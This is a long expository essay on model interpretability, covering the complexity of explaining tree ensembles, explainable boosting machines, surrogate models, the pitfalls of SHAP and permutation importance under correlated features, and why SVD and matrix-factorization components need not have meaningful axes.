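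Bassan and colleagues show that for any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, but a computer can find, in polynomial time, a sufficient set of features from which no single feature can be dropped. The number of trees still appears in the exponent of the running time, and under standard assumptions no method can avoid this. With 500 trees of eight end points each, there are more than 10⁴⁵¹ ways to choose one end point from every tree.

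They conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when interpretability matters. This advice is useful for computing explanations but less useful for human readers, who find deep trees hard to understand. Using fewer trees also loses some of the benefit of averaging.

### What hardness results can tell a reader

These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, and a particular model can be much easier. The eleven warning-sign trees belong to a class for which all five questions are hard, yet a computer can answer all five quickly by counting signs. Bassan and colleagues also cite work that translates tree ensembles into logical formulas and uses general-purpose solvers to find explanations. A hardness result means that no solver will be fast on every ensemble, but one may be fast on the ensemble a bank has fitted.

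The results also don't measure how well people understand a model. Barceló and colleagues say that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability, and that the ranking depends on the questions asked. By their measure, linear models do better than trees on finding the smallest sufficient reason but worse on counting. An explanation can also be easy to compute but of little use. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with 500 features almost instantly, but if that reason contains 200 features, it won't help a rejected applicant much.

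The Shapley row of the table needs a more specific qualification. The formula only adds and subtracts expected predictions, so if a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs:

φᵢ(f + g) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(g)

Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay with 8,000 boosted trees. If the features vary independently, as Bassan and colleagues assume, a computer can easily calculate each tree's Shapley values and add them up. The work grows in proportion to the number of trees.

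A vote breaks this rule, because converting a total into a yes or no is not addition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the complexity of computing Shapley values differs between tree ensembles that predict a quantity and those that vote on a class. Many boosted models that predict loan default add up log-odds and apply a cut-off only at the end. Their Shapley values are easy to compute for the log-odds but can be hard to compute for the final accept-or-reject decision.

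### Boosted trees that stay readable

The same additivity makes some very large ensembles easy to read. Suppose that each tree in a boosted model uses only one feature. One tree might add 0.3 to the log-odds of default if the balance is above $1,000 and subtract 0.1 otherwise, while another adds 0.5 above $1,800 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Together, they form one curve that is −0.3 up to $1,000, +0.1 from there to $1,800, and +0.8 above that. A thousand more trees that split on balance would add steps and change the heights, but the result would still be one curve. The same is true of every other feature, so the whole model is a GAM with one plot per feature.

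The explainable boosting machine (EBM), as described in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021), works this way. On the card data, it would start from a constant, fit several small bagged trees to the current errors using balance alone, and add a small fraction of their average to the model. It would then do the same with income, using the remaining errors, and then with student status, before returning to balance. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues stopped when more than 50 further trees had brought no improvement on held-back cases. Ten features and 3,000 rounds would produce at least 30,000 trees, but the analyst can add up each feature's trees into a single curve and keep only the ten curves.

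Ordinary boosting is greedy, picking whichever feature reduces the error most at each step. An EBM takes the features in turn, so correlated features tend to share the credit. Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the criminal records behind the debate over the COMPAS risk score. Overall loss differed by only about 0.5%, but the curve for race was nearly flat in the greedy version and clearly not flat in the regular EBM. A third GAM, fitted with smooth curves and only slightly less accurate than the greedy one, showed a strong effect of race. Each plot correctly describes its own model, so comparing them doesn't show which model, if any, is right about the defendants.

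The eleven warning-sign trees also fit the additive pattern. Each adds a step of height one on its own feature, and the threshold is six, so "count the signs" describes them completely. Interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, therefore make an ensemble hard to read, rather than the number of models in it. A tree that splits on several features can contain interactions, and voting can create them even among linear models that have none.

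Some questions about an EBM are still hard when its total is turned into a decision by a final cut-off. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses EBMs whose features each take one of a fixed number of values, such as balances sorted into bands. A computer can then find the lowest and highest point of every curve and rank the features by how far each could move the total. This quickly gives the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change, which are both hard to find for ordinary tree ensembles. Counting combinations is still hard, and so is computing the Shapley values of a yes-or-no decision. The paper also classifies most of the questions as hard when features are continuous. This should matter little for an ordinary EBM, because its curves have no more steps than its trees have splits, so a computer can list every step.

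Terms for pairs of features let a GAM represent interactions, but they make it harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with data on bike rentals. On working days, rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A plain GAM averages these two patterns into a single curve for the hour. A model with pair terms captures the difference but spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. Each pair term also depends on two features jointly, so a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature.

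The paper proposes drawing separate curves under stated conditions, here one for working days and one for days off. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from such curves than from heatmaps of pair terms. The study is small and its designers were testing their own method, but unlike the complexity results, it measures what people can read from a model.

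## Explaining a combined model after it is trained

A bank that has fitted a forest of 500 trees can try to explain it in two ways. It can fit a smaller model that makes the same or nearly the same predictions, and read that instead. Or it can keep the forest and calculate summaries of how its predictions vary with each feature.

### Fitting a surrogate

Analysts build a surrogate by fitting a short tree or a GAM to the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes, a method also called distillation. They usually judge the surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the forest's on new cases.

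In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods of turning a forest into something readable, using 67 data sets and 11 simulations. For predicting quantities, a small tree with a separate additive model at each end point matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of 28 data sets. They also checked whether each simpler model used the same features as the forest, and the methods that did best on one test often did poorly on the other. The forest's most typical tree matched the features best, but its predictions of quantities were comparatively far from the forest's, and in one simulation it had 671 splits. In another simulation, where the outcome depended on an either-or combination of two features, a set of rules came closest to the forest's predictions but relied on a different mix of features.

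High fidelity also does not guarantee accurate predictions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to neural networks and found that some with high fidelity predicted outcomes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The small part of a network's behaviour that a surrogate misses can be what made the network more accurate than a simpler model.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted one transparent model to a black box's risk scores and a second to the actual outcomes, then compared the two. If the curve for age is steeper in the first, for example, the black box may be giving age more weight than the outcomes justify. They also devised a test for whether the data lack features that the black box used, and found that ProPublica's data probably lack at least one that COMPAS used. Any surrogate fitted to those data can represent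 a missing feature only through others that correlate with it.

### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a forest into an exact surrogate, the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. Each split in the forest is a cut-off on one feature, and together the cut-offs divide all possible customers into boxes within which the forest's vote never changes. The algorithm builds the smallest tree for a large region from the smallest trees for its parts, and stores each result so that it solves no region twice. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with nine cut-offs each give 100 boxes, and ten such features give ten billion. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and even checking that a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard.

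The experiments used small forests of ten trees with at most eight end points each. The table gives the average number of end points.

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest end points | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
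| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

On three data sets the smallest exact tree had fewer end points than the forest, and on the other three it had several times as many. Much of the tree's size comes from covering inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training cases on one side. This reduced the breast cancer tree from 2,279 end points to 36, and average accuracy over the six data sets fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but not on every possible input, so it is again an approximate surrogate. On the breast cancer data its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so it must have disagreed with the forest on some test cases.

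*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) describes another exact method, which drops some of an ensemble's trees and reweights the rest so that no prediction changes. The problem is also NP-hard in general, but the method is feasible for large ensembles on real data. The result is still an ensemble, so it is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### Summaries of a model's behaviour

Permutation importance, which Breiman proposed along with random forests, requires a fitted model, a set of cases with known outcomes and a loss function. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature, such as balance, among the customers and measures how much the average loss rises. The result is one number per feature, which shows how much the model's accuracy relies on that feature but not whether a higher balance raises or lowers the predicted risk.

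A partial dependence curve shows the direction, and it doesn't require the outcomes. The analyst sets every customer's balance to $500, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other balances:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

The output is one curve per feature, averaged over customers. If a higher balance raises the prediction for some customers and lowers it for others, the curve can be flat. Plotting a separate line for each customer would show these differences.

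*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to one prediction at a time. SHAP takes the model, the case being explained and a background sample, which supplies values for features not yet included in the calculation. It returns one number per feature, and these numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. When the exact values are too hard to compute, software approximates them.

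LIME also explains one case at a time. It generates random variations of the case, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving the closest variations the most weight. The output is a slope for each feature, which holds only near that case. Because the variations are random, a second run can give different slopes. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore scores stability by explaining the same case repeatedly and comparing the results.

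All of these methods describe the model, and none of them shows that changing a customer's balance would change what the customer does.

### Two records of the same income

Suppose a bank records each customer's income twice, from a tax return and from bank statements, and the two figures almost always agree. The bank uses both to predict spending, measuring all three in standard deviations from their averages. On this scale, spending almost equals income. The four linear models below make practically identical predictions.

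| Model | Permutation importance (tax, bank) | Shapley values for a customer one unit above average (tax, bank) |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| bank | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| ½ tax + ½ bank | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 tax − 2 bank | 18, 8 | 3, −2 |

The permutation importances follow from a result in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). In a linear model fitted by least squares, permuting a feature raises the squared error by an average of twice the feature's squared weight times its variance. With independent shuffling, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. The slope of each partial dependence curve is the feature's weight, and LIME's slopes are the same apart from some shrinkage.

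Every row correctly describes its own model. The Shapley values always add up to 1, but how that total is divided among the features depends on which of the equivalent models the fitting procedure happened to produce. The permutation importances don't have a fixed total. If ten copies of income shared the weight equally, each would have an importance of only 0.02. Similarly, in scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies tumours with about 97% accuracy, yet no feature appears important.

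Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to a single model, stable when the model is refitted, and free of ties. The size of the problem depends on the ensemble. In their idealised account of boosting, whichever of two correlated features the first tree splits on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or about five times when ρ is 0.9. A random forest chooses features at random for each split, so it uses both, and their credit evens out as trees are added. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 refitted models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The averaged ranking is stable, but it describes the whole group of models, and only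 one of them may be in use.

Shuffling one copy of income also creates customers with a high income on their tax return and a low one in their bank records. The forest was never fitted to such cases, so its predictions for them are largely accidental. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases in which they knew every feature's true weight. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked the two above others with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly.

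*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP has the same flaw. One of its remedies is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. With two records of income, that part is tiny, so both would be scored as nearly unimportant even though income determines the outcome. These low scores correctly show how little each record adds to the other, but a reader could easily conclude that income doesn't matter.

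### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measures how much of a model its explanations convey. For each held-out case, Selbæk and Hammer read each feature's effect off its curve, add the effects to a constant, and compare the total with the model's prediction. They fit only the constant. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer first average them into curves. They also include accumulated local effects (ALE), a variant of partial dependence that moves each case only a short distance along a feature and so avoids most impossible combinations of feature values. The study covers 13 real data sets, 9 synthetic designs and 4 model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines.

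If the features are independent, the average prediction plus the centred partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation to the model in squared error. In that case, a curve's height at x, before centring, is the model's average prediction among cases where the feature equals x. The remainder after subtracting the constant and the curves is interaction. It averages to zero at every value of every feature, so no additional single-feature curve can capture any of it.

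For example, the earlier tree predicts 1 only for new customers with a missed payment, and its average prediction is 0.1. Starting from that average, the curves add 0.1 if the customer is new, subtract 0.1 if not, and add 0.4 for a missed payment. They therefore give 0.6 for a new customer with a missed payment, where the tree predicts 1, and 0.4 for an existing customer with a missed payment, where the tree predicts 0. The curves reproduce 56% of the variance in the tree's predictions, and no other pair of curves would do better.

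When features depend on one another, the guarantee fails. Selbæk and Hammer tested this by letting a regression rescale the curves, which cannot help in large samples if the features are independent. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3, rescaling improved the match by 1% to 2%. At 0.85, the improvement was 4% for random forests, 7% for boosting and 59% for neural networks. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because a tree's predictions for unusual inputs stay within the range of its end points, while a neural network's can be far more extreme.

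The table shows the results for the real data. An R² of 1 means the curves reproduce the model's predictions exactly, and an R² of 0 means they do no better than using the model's average prediction for every case. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It applies only to the 8 of the 13 real data sets that have yes-or-no outcomes, which include breast cancer, diabetes, spam and wine quality.

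| Predictor | R² against the black box, 13 data sets | AUC against true outcomes, 8 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four families) | – | 0.917 |
| GAM with spline curves, fitted to outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted to outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.540 | 0.845 |

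Even the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer put the loss from dependence at 1% to 2% for typical tabular data, but this seems too low. On their real data, rescaling raised the partial dependence score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%, although some of that may come from correcting other errors of scale. Their averages also exclude the data set with the worst failure they found, where the partial dependence curves for a support vector machine did far worse than predicting its average.

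### Whether a small measured loss is acceptable

Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, because the black box is more accurate than the GAM and its SHAP curves recover almost as much about the outcome as the GAM does. But the black box, which makes the decisions about the bank's customers, has an AUC of 0.917, while its curves reach 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this gap to interactions, so the accuracy gained by keeping the black box comes from the part that the curves can't show. The GAM's curves describe the GAM completely. On these data, getting that exact description means giving up 0.017 of AUC, unless, as Rudin claims is usually possible, a readable model can be made just as accurate.

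Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere. A born-again tree avoids this error, but it can have 890 end points. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) replies that a trustworthy surrogate is a manageable goal because fidelity can be measured. This answers the objection when the surrogate's predictions are wrong, because the bank can run both models on an applicant and see whether they agree. But that check can't detect when the models agree for different reasons, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Mairhöfer and colleagues' results show that this happens with forests too.

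*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to those of human experts, which people find useful even though they are also fallible. It recommends validating post-hoc explanations empirically and stating their limits. That works if the person using the explanation can validate it, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't.

Rudin directs the argument mainly at high-stakes decisions and at troubleshooting. It is strongest when a person is owed the reason for a particular decision, because a small average error doesn't guarantee that the reason given to that person is right. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a US lender that must tell applicants why it refused them. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, SHAP could rank either as the main reason, depending on the random seed used in training. Rudin also considers a judge who wants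 to account for the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves this out, but a judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not know that and can't tell how much to adjust it.

Accepting a measured loss is easier to justify when the question is about the model's average behaviour, such as which features a bank could stop collecting or whether predicted risk generally rises with balance. Rudin does not object to these uses and only suggests calling the results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

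Using explanations for troubleshooting is more contested. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) lists debugging among the proposed uses of post-hoc explanations, while Rudin objects that the analyst must then troubleshoot two models instead of one. An explanation can still help locate a problem. If SHAP attributes most of a forest's predictions to an account code that staff enter only after a default, the analyst can remove the code, refit the forest and see whether its accuracy falls sharply. But if no feature stands out, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because near-duplicate features can hide each other's importance.

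## Why the axes found by singular value decomposition need not mean anything

A model built on singular value decomposition (SVD) can be hard to interpret even if it has only two or three parts, because those parts need not correspond to anything outside the calculation. Ensembles, by contrast, are usually hard to interpret because they have many interacting parts. SVD rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, called components, and orders them by how much of the table each accounts for. Analysts use SVD and related methods to compress film ratings, gene measurements and word counts.

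### Splitting a table into layers

Suppose four viewers rate four films from one to five stars. Films 1 and 2 belong to one genre, films 3 and 4 to another, and each viewer likes only one of the genres.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewer 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewer 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Viewer 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SVD writes this table, or any other table A, as

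A = U S Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a list with one number per viewer, and each v is a list with one number per film. The product uvᵀ is a table in which each cell is the viewer's number times the film's number. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to one. Any two u lists are perpendicular (orthogonal), meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, and so are any two v lists. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative and run from largest to smallest. The matrix U holds the u lists as columns, V holds the v lists as columns, and S holds the singular values on its diagonal.

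Only two singular values of the film table are above zero. The first is 12, and both of its lists are ½(1, 1, 1, 1), so the first component puts 12 × ½ × ½ = 3 in every cell. The second is 8, and both of its lists are ½(1, 1, −1, −1), so the second component adds 2 where the film is in the viewer's favourite genre and subtracts 2 elsewhere, which gives the fives and the ones.

To compress a table, the analyst keeps the first k components and drops the rest. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no other sum of k such patterns is closer to the original in total squared error. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Keeping only the first component here leaves a 3 in all sixteen cells, each wrong by 2, for a total squared error of 64, or 8². Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2008), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, say this guarantee is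 a large part of why truncated SVD is the most common way to compress a table.

### Why the components are not the genres

A reader might call the first component "everything" and the second "genre one minus genre two". Neither is a genre. Most people would describe the table by saying how much each viewer likes each genre and which genre each film belongs to, and that description is also an exact sum of two patterns:

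A = (5, 5, 1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 5, 5)ᵀ(0, 0, 1, 1)

SVD cannot produce this sum, because the two lists of viewers' tastes are not perpendicular. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives 20 rather than 0. SVD would not choose a genre as its first component either, because it chooses the pattern that leaves the smallest squared error. A pattern that describes only the films of genre one leaves an error of 104, while "everything" leaves 64.

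Analysts often subtract each column's average before running SVD, a procedure called principal component analysis (PCA). In this table every film's average is 3, so subtracting it removes the "everything" axis and leaves only the contrast between the genres. The result is easier to read, but it has one axis where a person would see two genres. A viewer who loves both genres gets the same score on that axis as a viewer who hates both.

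PCA can find axes much closer to the ones a person would name. Rafalab's *Latent Factor Models*, a chapter of a data-science textbook, applies it to simulated ratings of six films by 120 users, with the averages already removed. The first two components account for over 85% of the variation. The chapter interprets one as separating mob films from romances and the other as separating films with Al Pacino from films without him.

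The weights fit those names less well than the signs do. On the first component, *Goodfellas* has a weight of 0.58 and *The Godfather* only 0.31, although both are mob films. The mob-against-romance and Pacino contrasts overlap, because Pacino is in two of the three mob films but only one of the three romances. Since the components have to be perpendicular, PCA returned a nearly clean Pacino axis and removed the overlap from the first component. Subtracting a third of the Pacino contrast from a plain mob-against-romance contrast and rescaling gives almost the same weights, 0.58 and 0.29. "Mob against romance" is a fair name for the first component, but its weights, read literally, would make *Goodfellas* nearly twice as much a mob film as *The Godfather*.

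With less familiar columns, even a rough name can be hard to find, because a component generally gives some weight to every column in the table. Drineas and colleagues give an example from a data set about people:

½ age − (1/√2) height + ½ income

"CUR matrix decompositions for improved data analysis" gives the example of the component ½ age − (1/√2) height + ½ income, and calls it "not particularly informative". Suppose we measure each feature in standard deviations from its average. Then a person two standard deviations older than average, a person with an income two above average, and a person 1.4 shorter than average all score 1, if they are average in the other features. It's hard to see what these three people have in common. The component also depends on the units. Recording income in cents instead of dollars multiplies its squared values by 10,000 and pulls the first component towards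 income. Measuring everything in standard deviations avoids this, but that is also a convention, and a different one would give different components.

In genetics, one component can mix thousands of genes. Drineas and colleagues observe that biologists typically understand a single gene but not a weighted sum of 6,000. They quote the biologists Kuruvilla, Park and Schreiber, who described many uses for such components but still called them "completely artificial" because they do not correspond to any actual expression profile. Kuruvilla and colleagues wanted to describe the data with real profiles instead. Drineas and colleagues' method does something similar by building the approximation from actual rows and columns of the table, though its error is slightly larger.

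### Arbitrary signs and near-ties

Multiplying both lists of a component by −1 leaves their product unchanged, so the software could just as well return "genre two minus genre one". *A Novel Dual Eigen-Analysis of Mouse Multi-Tissues' Expression Profiles*, a study of type 2 diabetes, chose the sign of each list of samples to suit its biological interpretation, which fixed the sign of the matching list of genes. An arbitrary sign does no harm within one analysis, but an analyst who refits the model on several samples and averages the first component may average a list with its own negative and get something close to zero.

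A more serious problem arises when two singular values are nearly equal. Suppose the table records hours watched instead of stars, and each viewer watches 5 hours of each film in their favourite genre and none of the others. Both singular values are then 10. The two genres are valid axes, but so are "everything" and "genre one minus genre two", and any rotation in between.

A tiny change to the data breaks the tie. If the fans of genre two watch 5.1 hours of each of their films, the singular values become 10.2 and 10, and the components are exactly the two genres. If everyone instead watches 0.1 hours of each film in the other genre, the singular values are 10.2 and 9.8, and the components are all the films together and the difference between the genres. Both changes alter cells by only 0.1 hours, but the resulting axes are 45 degrees apart. In the original table of stars, where the singular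 values are 12 and 8, raising the same block of fives to 5.1 turns the axes by only about 1.4 degrees.

*σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) explains that PCA recovers the axes that produced the data, up to sign, if those axes are perpendicular and their variances are clearly distinct. If some of the variances are equal, the axes in that group come out randomly rotated. The paper compares the first case to an ellipse, which has a long and a short axis to find, and the second to a circle, which looks the same from every direction.

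They also point out that variances in real data are never exactly equal, so the software may return the same arbitrary rotation every time. Running the calculation twice on the same data therefore doesn't test whether an axis is real. The analyst needs fresh data, or at least a different sample of the old data. Even an axis that reappears across samples may not be the one a person wants. The axes of the star-rating table, for example, are very stable but still aren't the genres.

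In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained the same model twice on the Russian Wikipedia, representing each word as a list of 100 numbers. Because such training is partly random, two runs generally differ by something close to a rotation. Zobnin used SVD to rotate each model to its own principal axes, then compared the words with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values on each axis. The leading axes matched well between runs, far better than before the rotation. The later axes had nearly equal singular values, so SVD could not determine them reliably.

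Several leading axes in the models he examined had a recognisable theme, such as foreign words or surnames. One picked out words from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which reflects the source of the text more than the Russian language.

Zobnin also proposed an interpretability score that is high when similar words have similar values on an axis. He proved that the total score over all axes is the same under every rotation, so SVD can raise the scores of the first axes only by lowering those of the others. For the films in the two-genre table, the "everything" axis scores 67% higher than either genre axis would. A high score seems to show mainly that an axis captures a lot of variation, and is weak evidence that the axis stands for something a person could name.

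### Factorizations that can rotate freely

What recommender researchers call "SVD" is usually the matrix factorization that did so well in the Netflix contest. As Koren and colleagues explain, ordinary SVD is undefined when cells are missing, as most were there. Earlier systems filled the gaps with estimates, which could distort the data. Matrix factorization instead chooses each viewer's list p and each film's list q to minimise

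Σ (r − p·q)² + λ(|p|² + |q|²)

over the known ratings r only. Here p·q is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ sets the penalty on large numbers, which limits overfitting.

In practice the model also includes some averages, which are easy to interpret. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than average, so Joe's expected rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. The factors, which model what the averages miss, are much harder to interpret.

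Suppose a viewer's list is (3, 1) and a film's is (2, 0). The prediction is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, on a ten-point scale. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees gives (2.83, −1.41) for the viewer and (1.41, −1.41) for the film. The prediction is now 4 + 2 = 6. The penalty is also unchanged, because the viewer's squares still add up to 10 and the film's to 4. The same holds for any rotation R of a viewer's list p and a film's list q, since (Rp)·(Rq) = p·q. Rotating every viewer's and film's list together therefore gives a model with the same predictions and penalty.

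The fitting procedure therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and its starting values, which are usually random, help determine which one it reaches. The film has none of the second factor before the rotation and equal amounts of both factors afterwards, so the finding that it has none of the second factor describes only one run of the software.

A linear autoencoder, a simple neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, has a similar problem. Kanavati and colleagues explain that training one to minimise the rebuilding error finds the same subspace as PCA (the same set of possible mixtures) but not the same axes. With either kind of model, an analyst can get ordered axes by running SVD on the fitted output, or can add a requirement that favours one rotation, such as having few non-zero weights.

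### Rescaling and cosine similarity

Companies also use factors to find similar items, such as a film like the one a customer has just watched. The usual measure is cosine similarity, q₁·q₂ / (|q₁| |q₂|), which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Rotating the factors does not change it, but stretching one of them does.

In the two-genre table, films of genre one can have the list (6, 4) and films of genre two (6, −4). Fans of genre one then have (½, ½) and fans of genre two (½, −½). The dot product of a film's list and a viewer's list gives the original rating, which is 5 for a fan's own genre and 1 for the other. If we multiply the second number of every film by 3 and divide the second number of every viewer by 3, the predictions stay the same, but the similarity between films changes.

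| Second number of each film multiplied by | Film 1 | Film 3 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (6, 0.4) | (6, −0.4) | 0.99 |
| 1 | (6, 4) | (6, −4) | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | (6, 6) | (6, −6) | 0 |
| 3 | (6, 12) | (6, −12) | −0.60 |

Rescaling the factors can make the same two films come out as nearly identical, unrelated or opposed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that whether a model allows this rescaling depends on the penalty. Koren and colleagues' formula penalises the viewers' and the films' numbers separately, which discourages lopsided scaling and makes the fitted cosines unique. For the second factor here, the squares in the balanced scaling total 8 for the viewers and 8 for the films, or 16 in all. Tripling the films' numbers and dividing the viewers' by three would raise the total to about 73.

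If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of factors, rescaling the factors without changing their product leaves the penalty unchanged, so the cosine similarities are arbitrary. In a model with as many factors as items, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Analysts still have a good reason to use this penalty. In linear models, it is equivalent to training with parts of the input randomly deleted. In earlier experiments, it predicted held-out data better than separate penalties on the two sets of factors, even though separate penalties don't leave the similarities arbitrary.

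Steck and colleagues illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. They fitted 50 factors with the product penalty, and three reasonable rescalings of the result gave very different similarities between items. One of their remedies is to compare predicted ratings instead of factors, since rescaling does not change the predictions.

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different penalties. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of models that turn text into lists of numbers, and offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. Separate penalties give unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines match what people mean by similar.

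### Names people have given to components

Koren and colleagues drew a well-known map of films from the first two factors of the Netflix ratings. The horizontal axis runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The vertical axis has quirky independent films like *Punch-Drunk Love* at the top and formulaic mainstream ones like *Armageddon* at the bottom. Koren and colleagues write that anyone familiar with the films can see clear meaning in the factors.

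The map shows persuasively which films appeal to the same people, but it is weaker evidence that these particular axes mean something. *Kill Bill* is in the top left corner and *The Sound of Music* is in the bottom right. If we turned the map by 45 degrees, one axis would run from arty violence to wholesome crowd-pleasers, which is about as easy to name as the original. We already have to describe each end of the horizontal axis by genre, audience, seriousness and the sex of the lead.

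Two factors are also a small part of such a model, since Koren and colleagues suggest 20 to 100 as typical. On the two-factor map, *Annie Hall* sits next to *Citizen Kane*, and only the third factor separates them. Koren and colleagues warn that some factors may be "completely uninterpretable". They also found that adding factors kept lowering the error, in models with up to 1,500 of them, so the most accurate models have the most factors to interpret.

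An example from medicine has firmer support. *rCUR* (Bodor, Csabai and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study that applied PCA to 22,283 gene-expression values from each of 5,372 human samples. Its researchers named the first component the "hematopoietic" (blood-forming) axis because it separated samples of blood-forming tissue from the others, and the second the "malignancy" axis because it separated cancers from healthy tissue. Each sample's tissue and disease were recorded independently of the PCA, so anyone can check whether the axes separate these groups.

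Bodor and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the 250 most influential measurements and got a very similar pattern. The names therefore seem to describe a real difference among the samples, but they don't explain the 22,283 individual weights, because a small set of genes can produce nearly the same axis.

*Mining gene expression data by interpreting principal components* describes a systematic procedure for naming components. For each component, the analyst finds the genes that influence it most and the conditions under which those genes vary, then looks for a hypothesis that would explain both. This seems reasonable, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis. McCaffrey and Machery object to skipping that step. They were responding to a proposal that neuroscientists revise their categories of mental abilities based on brain activity across many tasks. They argue that this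 mistakes the abstract output of a mathematical technique for real psychological entities, an error philosophers call reification.

### What does not depend on the axes

Rotating the axes within a subspace leaves the subspace unchanged. Every row of the two-genre table can be written as a mixture of "everything" and the difference, or as a mixture of the two genres, because both pairs of axes span the same plane. The subspace can also remain stable when small changes in the data turn the axes. In the hours-watched example, changes of 0.1 hours turned the axes by 45 degrees, but the two components together still reproduce every cell to within 0.1 hours of its original value.

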